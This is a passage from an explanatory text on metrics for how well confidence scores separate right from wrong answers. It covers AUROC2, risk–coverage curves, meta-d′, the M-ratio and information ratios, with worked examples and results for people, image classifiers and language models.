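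Rounding an informative score usually lowers its AUROC2. In the face-memory test, Participant A reported only high or low confidence, and the model gives an AUROC2 of 0.73 for those reports. If A had the same memory and gave the same answers, but reported the exact distance of each face's familiarity from the criterion, the AUROC2 would be 0.80.

Language models asked to rate their confidence as a number often use only a few values. Dai and Wang tested six models on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers. On a scale of 60 to 100, with 60 labelled as no confidence, the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

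So many ties at the top of the scale limit AUROC2. On the exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82% of the time overall and 83% of the time when it reported 100, which it did for 66% of questions. It follows that about 67% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones had the top score. A wrong answer with the top score can tie with a right one but never lose to it. Even if every other pair were in the correct order, AUROC2 could be at most

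0.38 + ½ × 0.67 × 0.62 ≈ 0.58

The corresponding limits are 0.63 for the mathematics and 0.64 for the misconceptions. Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79 across the three, which is impossible given their other figures. The clustering may well be real, but their AUROC2 values are not safe to use until someone explains the discrepancy.

A model's stated confidence can fail to separate its correct answers from its errors even when its output probabilities help to do so. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) tested Google's MedGemma on sorting images of bowel tissue into nine types. When the model was asked for a single confidence figure, that figure's AUROC2 was 0.4975, which is about chance. A score computed from the model's output probabilities identified errors better than any confidence it stated.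 The score measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the leading candidates for the first meaningful word of its reply.

The wording of the request also affected the model's answers. When Sinhal and colleagues asked for probabilities for all nine types instead of a ranked top three, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points on one of their two image sets. They traced the loss to an instruction that forbade the model to reason or name a chosen answer. Changing how one asks for confidence can therefore change which errors the confidence scores must separate from correct answers.

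### Sampling error

The AUROC2 of 0.75 for the ten photographs is very imprecise. Without the wrong answer at 0.85, it would be 16/18, or 0.89. Hanley and McNeil's widely used 1982 approximation gives a standard error of 0.16, so the data are compatible with anything from no separation to perfect separation.

The approximation also shows why the number of errors matters so much. Suppose a classifier gets 950 images right and 50 wrong, with an AUROC2 of 0.85. There are 47,500 pairs of right and wrong answers, but they are far from independent because each wrong answer appears in 950 of them. The standard error is about 0.02, so readouts scoring 0.85 and 0.87 would be hard to tell apart unless they were compared on the same answers.

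Many researchers use a *bootstrap* instead of a formula. Thousands of times, they draw a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Cacioli did this 2,000 times for each estimate in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for marking errors like those that inflated Mistral's AUROC2 in an earlier version of the study.

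### Declining to answer

The main practical use of a confidence score is *selective prediction*, in which a classifier answers only when its score is high enough and leaves the other cases to someone else, such as a radiologist. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

For the ten photographs, answering everything gives a risk of 40%. A threshold of 0.60 gives 60% coverage and a risk of one in six, or 17%. Raising the threshold further can increase the risk. At 30% coverage it is 33%, because one of the three most confident answers, the one at 0.85, is wrong. The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

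Rabanser and Papernot compare such curves with a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a classifier is 60% accurate, a perfect ranking makes no errors up to 60% coverage. Beyond that, errors are unavoidable, and at 80% coverage at least 25% of the accepted answers are wrong.

AUROC2 doesn't determine the risk, partly because risk depends on accuracy. If a is the accuracy, H the Type-2 hit rate and F the Type-2 false-alarm rate at some threshold, then

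selective risk = (1 − a)F / [aH + (1 − a)F]

With H = 5/6 and F = 1/4, as at the 0.60 threshold, an accuracy of 60% gives a risk of 17%. A classifier with the same Type-2 ROC curve and an accuracy of 90% would have a risk of 3% and would answer more cases.

The language models Cacioli tested show the same effect. Llama-3-8B-Base had an AUROC2 of 0.847 on trivia questions, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had 0.760. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised Llama's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama's confidence better separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and its accuracy rose more, but Gemma still made fewer errors on the answers that were kept.

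The position of the errors in the ranking matters too. Here are two rankings of ten answers, from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong. Both have six right answers and 18 of 24 right-wrong pairs in the correct order.

| | W R R R R R R W W W | R R R R W W R W W R |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Risk at 10% coverage | 100% | 0% |
| Risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Risk at 70% coverage | 14% | 29% |
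| Average risk over all coverages | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The ranking on the right is better for automating 40% of cases, and the one on the left is better for automating 70%. At 10% coverage, the ranking on the left is worse than accepting answers at random, which would give an average risk of 40%. An above-chance area therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement at every coverage. *Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* (2026), a paper on estimating physical systems from partial measurements, includes the same warning.

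The last row of the table is the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), the most common single-number summary of selective prediction. AURC gives more weight to errors ranked higher, because a wrong answer at the top of the ranking counts towards the risk at every coverage, and at low coverage it is one of only a few answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC as a weighted sum of errors. In that sum, with ten answers, an error in first place has 29 times the weight of one in last place.

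Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this is excessive. On one standard set of photographs, AURC favoured the method with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking, because the better method had a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Traub and colleagues propose counting accepted errors as a share of *all* cases instead of accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC2:

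AUGRC = (1 − AUROC2) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Both rankings in the table score 0.14. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) still uses a version of AURC because it emphasises confident errors, and finds that it mostly agrees with AUGRC on the paper's own data. That is a reasonable choice for malware, where a program wrongly marked "safe" with high confidence may never be checked again. AUGRC has the opposite drawback, since it scores the two rankings above equally, although they suit different users.

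When the intended coverage is known, reporting the risk at that coverage is simpler. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for Qwen-7B on school science questions. Using the model's check of its own answer as the score, instead of the answer's average log-probability, cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. With a maximum error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%. On a test of common misconceptions, the gain was much smaller, and another score based on log-probabilities did better than the self-check.

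*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage, because a system that withholds half its answers at random will halve the number of false statements it makes without getting any better at spotting them. Answers without a usable score need similar care. In the bowel-tissue study, asking for nine probabilities produced none on about 8% of images. All the measurable benefit of that format came from handing those images over first, not from the probabilities on the remaining images.

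### Setting the threshold

A ranking doesn't specify where to stop accepting answers, which depends on what mistakes cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong one a cost of L and an unnecessary refusal a cost of C. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 9 and a refusal loses 2, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.70. If a mistake loses 99 points instead, the threshold rises to 0.97. Two medical questions answered with equal confidence may therefore call for different decisions, and a single threshold cannot produce both.

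Lei and colleagues compared 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered more of the answerable questions than GPT-5 (75% vs. 61%) but refused fewer of the others (62% vs. 80%), and its overall score was slightly lower (0.730 vs. 0.735). The score depends on other language models' judgements of how harmful each mistake would be, so a difference this small may not mean much.

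The formula for the threshold requires a probability, so calibration matters even though it has no effect on AUROC2. A threshold of 0.70 accepts five of the ten photographs using the original scores, but three using the squared scores. Someone with labelled examples can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from observed error rates, since 0.60 on the original scores and 0.36 on the squared scores accept the same six photographs.

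## Why the score rises with accuracy, and the meta-d′ correction

Ana and Ben each take a quiz of 100 questions with two possible answers. Ana knows 20 of the answers and guesses the other 80, half of them correctly, so she gets 60 right. Ben knows 50 and guesses 50, so he gets 75 right. Both always know when they are guessing, and they report high confidence when they know the answer and low confidence when they guess. Neither could judge their own answers any better, because nobody can predict which guesses will be right. Ana's AUROC2 is nevertheless 0.67, while Ben's is 0.83.

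The gap comes from lucky guesses. Of Ana's 60 right answers, 40 are guesses with the same low confidence as her 40 wrong answers. Each tie counts as half, so her AUROC2 is 20/60 + ½ × 40/60 = 0.67. Only 25 of Ben's 75 right answers are guesses. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains that the worse someone is at a task, the more they have to guess, and the lower their AUROC2 becomes, even if their confidence is as informative as it could be.

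### The best possible score

Signal detection theory gives the same result without assuming a sharp line between knowing and guessing. In the face-memory model, x is the evidence and the two means lie at −m and +m, where m = d′/2. If the two kinds of stimulus are equally common and the criterion is at zero, the best available confidence score is |x|, the distance from the criterion.

The two kinds of stimulus mirror each other, so it is enough to consider the ones with mean +m. The observer gets these right when x is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(m). An error with confidence t means that x was −t. Among errors, confidence t therefore has the density φ(t + m)/Φ(−m), where φ is the standard normal curve. A right answer has confidence above t with probability Φ(m − t)/Φ(m). Multiplying these two expressions, adding up over all values of t and writing u for t + m gives

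AUROC2 = [∫ from m to ∞ of φ(u) Φ(2m − u) du] / [Φ(m) Φ(−m)]

The integral has to be worked out numerically.

| d′ | Accuracy | Best possible AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An observer with a d′ of 1 (69% accuracy) and one with a d′ of 2 (84% accuracy) differ by 0.14 in AUROC2, even when both use all the information they have. A two-class classifier with 84% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.75 therefore scores higher than the first observer but lower than the second, which has the same accuracy as the classifier.

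The score rises with d′, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, worked out the best possible Type-2 ROC curves for observers who favour one answer. With a d′ of 1, moving the criterion from the midpoint to 2.5 standard deviations above it makes an observer say "absent" to almost everything, and accuracy falls from 69% to 51%. The stimulus was then absent for nearly all the right answers and present for nearly all the wrong ones, so telling right from wrong is almost the same task as telling absent from present, for which the area is 0.76. As a result, the best possible AUROC2 rises by 0.10 even though accuracy falls.

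### Different classifiers make different errors

Machine-learning researchers have a related objection. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, concluded that models can't be compared directly because each one makes its own errors, and Corbière concluded the same two years later. Ashukha and colleagues contrast this with detecting unusual inputs, where the photographs to pick out are usually the same for every model.

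This objection is harder to answer than the one from signal detection theory, because no adjustment for accuracy will fix it. Two networks with the same d′ can fail on different photographs, and some errors are easier to spot than others. For the signal detection objection, the table above suggests a remedy, which is to compare each observer with the best score at the same d′.

The effect of accuracy on AUROC2 becomes a problem when someone attributes a difference in AUROC2 to the confidence score alone. It matters less to a hospital choosing between two complete systems, which can compare their error rates at the intended coverage. Ashukha and colleagues similarly recommend plotting accuracy against the number of answers rejected.

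Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, nonetheless used the measure to compare 523 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They argue that AUROC2 is better than the area under the risk–coverage curve for comparing networks that differ in accuracy. In one of their examples, EfficientNet-V2-XL beat ViT-B/32-SAM on both accuracy and that area. Yet its accuracy on the remaining photographs never rose above 95% as coverage was reduced, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM's exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

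The survey also shows that AUROC2 does not always rise with accuracy. Within a family of networks with similar designs, the two were strongly correlated, but the direction depended on the family. Larger, more accurate networks had higher AUROC2 values in the DLA family but lower values in the XCiT family.

Accuracy isn't the only influence on AUROC2, but the XCiT result doesn't show that it has no influence. If more information raises the best possible score with 1,000 classes as it does with two, the larger XCiT networks should have scored higher. In that case, their confidence must have become less efficient, and by more than the fall in AUROC2 suggests. The DLA family's higher scores might be just a by-product of better answers.

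### Comparisons that survive

It is safest to compare different confidence scores for the same answers, because the errors to detect are then identical. Temperature scaling allows this comparison because it leaves a network's answers unchanged. Galil and colleagues found that it consistently and substantially improved AUROC2, but it hardly helped the networks that Rabanser and Papernot tested. Galil and colleagues also found large gains from distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's output probabilities. But a distilled network gives different answers from an ordinary one, so part of that gain could come from a change in its errors.

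The mix of cases in a test can determine which of two confidence scores has the higher AUROC2, even when both rate the same answers. Suppose a test contains sharp and blurry photographs, and a classifier gets half of each kind right. The first score is always 0.9 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones on sharp photographs, and 0.4 and 0.3 on blurry ones, so its AUROC2 is 1 within each kind. In an even mixture of the two, its AUROC2 drops to 0.75, because right answers about blurry photographs score lower than wrong answers about sharp ones. A second score that orders 80% of pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, whichever kinds they come from, has a lower AUROC2 than the first on each kind alone but a higher one on the mixture.

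Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in real data. They computed 35 confidence scores for each of 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B gave to questions from four tasks, then compared all 595 pairs of scores. In 66 pairs, one score had the higher AUROC on every task separately but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. Adjusting each score to have the same distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals.

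Their results for an image classifier were more reassuring. The researchers used degraded photographs and grouped the types of damage into four families. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the same score won in every family, and on a held-out set of images all 15 wins held for any mixture of the families. When they treated each of the 15 types of damage as its own group, they confirmed 10 of 14 wins, found one clear reversal and could not settle the other three. Their method does not cover comparisons between different classifiers, for the reason Ashukha and colleagues gave.

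Matching accuracy is another option. Psychologists often use a "staircase", which makes the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones until everyone gets about the same share right. Guggenmos warns that this mixes easy and hard trials, which can inflate measures of metacognition. Matching networks this way would mean giving each one different photographs. Matching removes the most obvious source of unfairness, but the classifiers still make different errors.

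### Fitting meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau's measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers infer it from those ratings, whereas the table above starts from d′ and gives the best possible confidence.

The raw data are counts of each combination of stimulus, answer and rating, so two stimuli, two answers and a five-point scale give 20 counts. The researchers first calculate d′ and the criterion c in the usual way, using the answers without the ratings. They then fit a second copy of the model to the ratings by adjusting meta-d′ and the confidence criteria that separate one rating from the next. A five-point scale needs four of these criteria for each answer.

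For any trial values, the model gives the probability of each rating. In the face-memory test, for instance, let m* be half of meta-d′, c* the model's criterion for saying "old", and t the criterion for high confidence in that answer. Then

P(high confidence, given an old face called "old") = Φ(m* − t) / Φ(m* − c*)

The numerator is the share of old faces familiar enough for a confident "old", and the denominator is the share familiar enough for any "old". A computer multiplies the logarithm of each such probability by the corresponding count, adds up the results and searches for the values that maximize the total. Because the probabilities apply within each combination of stimulus and answer, a high share of right answers doesn't by itself raise meta-d′.

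We also have to choose where to put the criterion, because the best possible confidence depends on it. Maniscalco and Lau fix its position relative to the two means by keeping the ratio c/d′ the same in both copies of the model. For example, someone with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1 says "old" to about 35% of the faces. If their ratings imply a meta-d′ of 1, an imaginary observer with the criterion still at 1 would say "old" to only 19%. Moving the criterion to one third raises this to 38%, which is much closer to the real person's behaviour.

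Participant A in the face-memory test had a d′ of 2 and reported high confidence for 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. The model predicts exactly these percentages for an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, so A's meta-d′ is also 2. Suppose Participant C gives the same answers as A but reports high confidence for 58% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce those percentages by reporting high confidence whenever the evidence lay more than 0.75 from the criterion, so C has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1.

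Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which is 1 for Participant A and 0.5 for C. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings are as informative as the theory allows, given the answers. If the ratio is below 1, some of the information behind the answers seems not to have reached the ratings. It can also exceed 1 when someone has to answer in a hurry but keeps taking in evidence before rating their confidence, which Barrett and colleagues confirmed with a model of this situation.

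Meta-d′ doesn't identify why it falls short of d′. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials with a d′ of 2, adding random noise to the evidence between each answer and its rating. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07. They call the measure descriptive, not explanatory, because other kinds of interference could produce the same number.

### When the M-ratio misleads

Ben's quiz shows how an M-ratio can come out too high. He got 75% of the questions right with an AUROC2 of 0.83, but an unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy reaches only 0.71. Ben seems to do better than the ideal because the quiz mixed questions he knew with questions he knew nothing about, and such a mixture doesn't fit two normal distributions of equal width. Some variation in difficulty is harmless, since the spread of each distribution already allows for it, but a test with many very easy and many very hard items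 can inflate the M-ratio.

Small counts can also make meta-d′ unreliable. If a participant makes no confident errors, one of the counts is zero, and the usual fix, adding a fraction to every count, can bias the result. Barrett and colleagues advise against using meta-d′ when any of the hit or false-alarm rates is below 0.05 or above 0.95, because a tiny change in the data can then change the estimate a lot. Accurate classifiers with good confidence scores are especially likely to have rates this extreme.

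*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) offers a partial solution for groups. It estimates everyone's M-ratio together, instead of fitting each person separately and averaging the results. It assumes that individual values cluster around a group value, and the less data a person has, the more their estimate is pulled towards that value. The method gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and zero counts need no adjustment. It uses the logarithm of the M-ratio, so that half and double the expected value count as equally far from it. It was designed for studies such as those comparing patients with healthy people. For networks, the group could be several training runs of one design.

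### How well the correction works in people

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six datasets from people doing two-choice visual tasks. Five were uncorrected measures, including AUROC2 and meta-d′. Ten more came from correcting each of those five in two ways, dividing it by the value expected from signal detection theory and subtracting that value from it. The last two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, came from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong.

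As a basic check that the measures worked, Rahnev altered the data, lowering confidence by one point on a few right answers and raising it by one point on a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Rahnev then used three of the datasets for a more demanding test, which was whether the measures stayed the same when the task became easier. The table gives the average change as Cohen's d, the difference between easy and hard trials in units of standard deviation. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small and those above 0.8 large.

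| Measure | Effect of an easier task |
|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 2.29 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) | −0.18 |
| AUROC2 divided by its expected value | −0.39 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 |
| meta-noise | −0.29 |
| meta-uncertainty | 0.06 |

All five uncorrected measures rose steeply. Dividing by the expected value removed most of the effect and slightly overcorrected, while subtracting it overcorrected more.

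Dividing AUROC2 by the best possible value, the most natural correction given the ideal-observer table, did worse than the M-ratio. Part of the reason may be that random confidence ratings give an AUROC2 of 0.5 instead of 0. Someone who rates confidence at random therefore gets 0.50/0.66, or 0.76, at a d′ of 1, but 0.50/0.80, or 0.63, at a d′ of 2. The M-ratio avoids this problem because random ratings give a meta-d′ of zero at any d′.

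Meta-uncertainty had the smallest effect in the table, but it was much less precise than the other measures, and noise can hide a real dependence. The M-ratio also has a weakness, since it is somewhat higher for people who tend to give high confidence ratings (Cohen's d = 0.27). Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default because none of the alternatives was clearly better overall. Meta-noise did about as well and rests on explicit assumptions, but it takes more computation and its software is less widely available. Rahnev also advises using tasks with a d′ above 1, because dividing by a number close to zero makes any ratio unstable, and warns against automatically reading an M-ratio below 1 as lost information.

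Guggenmos had already found some of these problems in a much larger collection of experiments, with 6,912 participants. The M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit of d′. With Fleming's group method it fell by 0.19, so that method doesn't remove the dependence on accuracy. The M-ratio was also unreliable in short experiments. When Guggenmos split each person's trials in half, the M-ratios from the two halves correlated at 0.6 or less if each half had fewer than 400 trials. Guggenmos therefore recommends at least 400 trials.

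Rahnev got correlations above 0.83 with only 100 trials, and suggests that many of the experiments in the larger collection mixed several conditions. Agreement between days was much worse, with a reliability of 0.42 for the M-ratio at 400 trials a day, compared with 0.84 for d′.

Most of these reliability problems matter less for neural networks. A fixed network's performance doesn't vary from day to day, and a researcher can run it on thousands of inputs. But a very accurate network can still make too few errors for a reliable estimate.

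### Three language models, three tasks

Servajean and Servajean had this problem when they measured the M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model had to decide whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". The model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply, with a new conversation for every sentence. Most tasks used 10,000 sentences per model. The opinion task, where d′ was above 3, used 20,000, on which an unbiased observer would make only about 1,000 errors.

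| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
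| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so on this measure every model's ratings did not reflect all the information behind its answers. Within each task, comparing the models by AUROC2 or by M-ratio gave mostly the same result, with DeepSeek behind on the opinion task and GPT-5 ahead on the other two.

The measures diverge more when the task changes. GPT-5's M-ratio stays between 0.83 and 0.87, while its AUROC2 drops from 0.874 on the opinion task to 0.726 on speech and writing. Someone looking only at AUROC2 might conclude that GPT-5 is much worse at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones on some tasks than on others. Across all nine rows, AUROC2 and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

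DeepSeek on the opinion task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on speech and writing (0.805 vs. 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 vs. 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to show how AUROC2 can mislead, and they attribute the reversal to DeepSeek's higher d′ (3.24 vs. 2.30).

Coarse ratings probably contributed as well. With a fine-grained scale, unbiased ideal observers with the same meta-d′ values would have AUROC2 values of about 0.83 and 0.77. DeepSeek's actual score is only slightly below its ideal value, but Mistral's is 0.10 lower. The models used the whole five-point scale only on the opinion task, and tied ratings between right and wrong answers usually lower AUROC2. Meta-d′ accounts for coarse ratings by estimating the boundaries between them. This requires assuming normal distributions, and that assumption is harder to check when a model uses fewer ratings.

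The sentences may also have inflated the M-ratios. Some opinions are obvious and others are ambiguous even to people, so the tests could resemble Ben's quiz. Differences between the models' M-ratios on the same task are safer to interpret than how far each ratio is from 1, because all three models were given the same kind of material.

In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if it was wrong, without telling them to give it less often. GPT-5 gave the risky answer less readily in every task. On the missing-word task, its criterion moved from −0.03 to −1.43 when one answer was risky and to 0.77 when the other was. The other two models' criteria usually moved in the expected direction too, but by less. The warnings sometimes changed d′ as well, and GPT-5's d′ on the missing-word task differed by as much as 41% between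 conditions. Adding such a warning to a prompt may therefore change a model's AUROC2 through both its criterion and its ability at the task.

### What the M-ratio can measure in a classifier

The language models wrote their ratings separately from their answers, so information could get lost between the two. This can't happen in an ordinary two-class network with a softmax readout, because its answer and its confidence both come from the difference between its two logits. If these differences follow two normal distributions with equal variance, the M-ratio is 1 regardless of the network's accuracy. An M-ratio of 0.8 would mean that the distributions don't meet this condition, and it would be a poor measure of how well the readout uses the evidence.

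The M-ratio is more useful when a classifier's confidence comes from a separate source, such as a written rating or a second network trained to predict errors. But the standard version works only for tasks with exactly two possible answers, and most image classifiers choose among many more.

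## Measures for tasks with many possible answers

Meta-d′ is calculated from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which exist only when a task has two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes can make six kinds of error, and no single d′ describes them all. The problem is greater with trivia questions, which a language model can answer with any string of words. Rahnev tested the 17 measures only on two-choice tasks because most of them don't apply to other tasks, and Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, lists the same restriction among the faults of meta-d′. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* rules out meta-d′ for open-ended questions.

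Researchers can avoid the restriction by using tasks that originally have only two answers, as Servajean and Servajean did. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method that converts multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones. This changes the test, because a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" can't mistake the animal for a fox. Its errors and confidence may therefore be quite different from those on the original task.

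### Why relabelling fails

Another approach keeps the original task and relabels the results. Correct decisions replace the old faces, incorrect decisions replace the new faces, and a confidence score in the upper half of the scale replaces the answer "old". Standard software will then calculate a d′, a meta-d′ and an M-ratio.

Suppose a classifier with many classes gives 100 answers, half of them with high confidence.

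| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Low confidence | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The "hit rate" is 45/60, or 0.75, and the "false-alarm rate" is 5/40, or 0.125, which gives a d′ of 1.82. This d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is the purpose of meta-d′, whereas d′ in the face-memory test measured how well the participant told old faces from new ones. If the classifier assigned its confidence by tossing a coin, this d′ would drop to zero, although the classifier would still get 60 answers right.

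With a finer confidence scale, d′ comes from the middle cut-off and meta-d′ from the cut-offs on either side, but both are calculated from the same table of correctness against confidence. If the scores of the right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width, every cut-off implies the same distance between them. Meta-d′ then equals d′, and the M-ratio is 1 whether the distributions are 2 standard deviations apart and the confidence is excellent, or 0.2 apart and the confidence is nearly worthless.

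The ratio can still differ from 1 if the distributions have other shapes or unequal widths. When Cacioli calculated the M-ratio this way for four language models, it ranked them in almost the same order as the relative widths of the two distributions did (rank correlation 0.95).

Chance can also change the ratio, especially when d′ is small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, once with the model's weights in a compressed format and once in a 16-bit format. Both runs used the relabelling method.

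| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The subjects rank in the same order by AUROC2 in both formats, but their rankings by M-ratio are uncorrelated. Cacioli concluded that compression reorders the subjects by M-ratio because it changes d′ more in some than in others, and recommended AUROC2 for work across formats.

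The recommendation is sensible, but the rearrangement may be mostly noise. The eight M-ratios average 1.00, as expected if each were the ratio of two noisy measurements of the same quantity. All eight d′ values were below 0.9, and Rahnev advises against dividing by values that low. Science also changed rank without a change of format. It had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects (0.79) on an earlier set of questions, also with compressed weights, and the highest on the new set.

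Because of that earlier figure, Cacioli trained the model on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence in correct answers. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, but meta-d′ did not measurably improve.

### Counting information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure that needs only the correctness of each answer and the confidence attached to it. It is based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a share p of the answers is right, the entropy of correctness is

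H(correct) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the answers are right, since correctness is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, and 0 when all of them are right or all are wrong. Knowing the confidence in an answer usually makes its correctness less uncertain. The average reduction is the *mutual information* between the two, and dividing it by the original entropy gives the *metacognitive information ratio*, written meta-I2r:

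meta-I2r = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

It runs from 0, when confidence has no bearing on correctness, to 1, when confidence settles the matter every time.

In the table of 100 answers, 60% are right, so the entropy of correctness is 0.971 bits. Among the high-confidence answers, 90% are right, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Among the low-confidence answers, 30% are right, which leaves 0.881 bits. The two groups are the same size, so the average is 0.675 bits. Confidence therefore removes 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits, and the ratio is 0.296/0.971, or 0.30.

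Ratios like this can be low even when confidence seems quite good. In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged which way faint striped patterns were tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials. When the confidence scale was split into high and low at the best point, 415 of the 420 high-confidence answers were right. But confidence removed only 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right, a ratio of 0.16, because most of the low-confidence answers were also right.

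The formula works for two classes, a thousand classes or free text, but it does not correct for ability, which the M-ratio tries to do. Ana knew 20 of her 100 quiz answers and Ben knew 50 of his. Both guessed the rest and flagged every guess, but Ana's ratio is 0.18 and Ben's is 0.38. Dayan's second version, meta-I1r, divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide, but it again requires a two-choice task.

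The ratio also doesn't show whether high confidence goes with correct or incorrect decisions. Swapping the "high confidence" and "low confidence" reports would leave the mutual information unchanged. The heatmap score that ranked missed findings on chest X-rays backwards would look useful on this measure, although its AUROC2 was well below 0.5. It is safest to report both the ratio and AUROC2.

Cacioli cites Fitousi as having validated Dayan's measure for tasks with many possible answers, but Fitousi writes that it "does not apply" to multi-alternative choice and proposes another measure, meta-I′, instead. Fitousi's objection seems mistaken, since an answer to a question with four options is still either right or wrong. Meta-I′ also measures something different, which Fitousi defines as the mutual information between the response and the pair formed by confidence and stimulus. A classifier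 that sorts four equally common classes perfectly, with the same confidence every time, would get the maximum of 2 bits, although its confidence contains no information.

### Bins and small samples

Calculating the ratio from a continuous score requires sorting the scores into bins, and the result depends on the number of bins. Suppose the 50 high-confidence answers above consist of 25 with very high confidence, all correct, and 25 with fairly high confidence, 20 of them correct. Using three bins instead of two raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.36. Dayan counts this as an advantage over the M-ratio, because someone who can reliably distinguish more levels of confidence is giving more information. In the tilted-pattern data, the measured information increased on average with the number of bins, up to ten.

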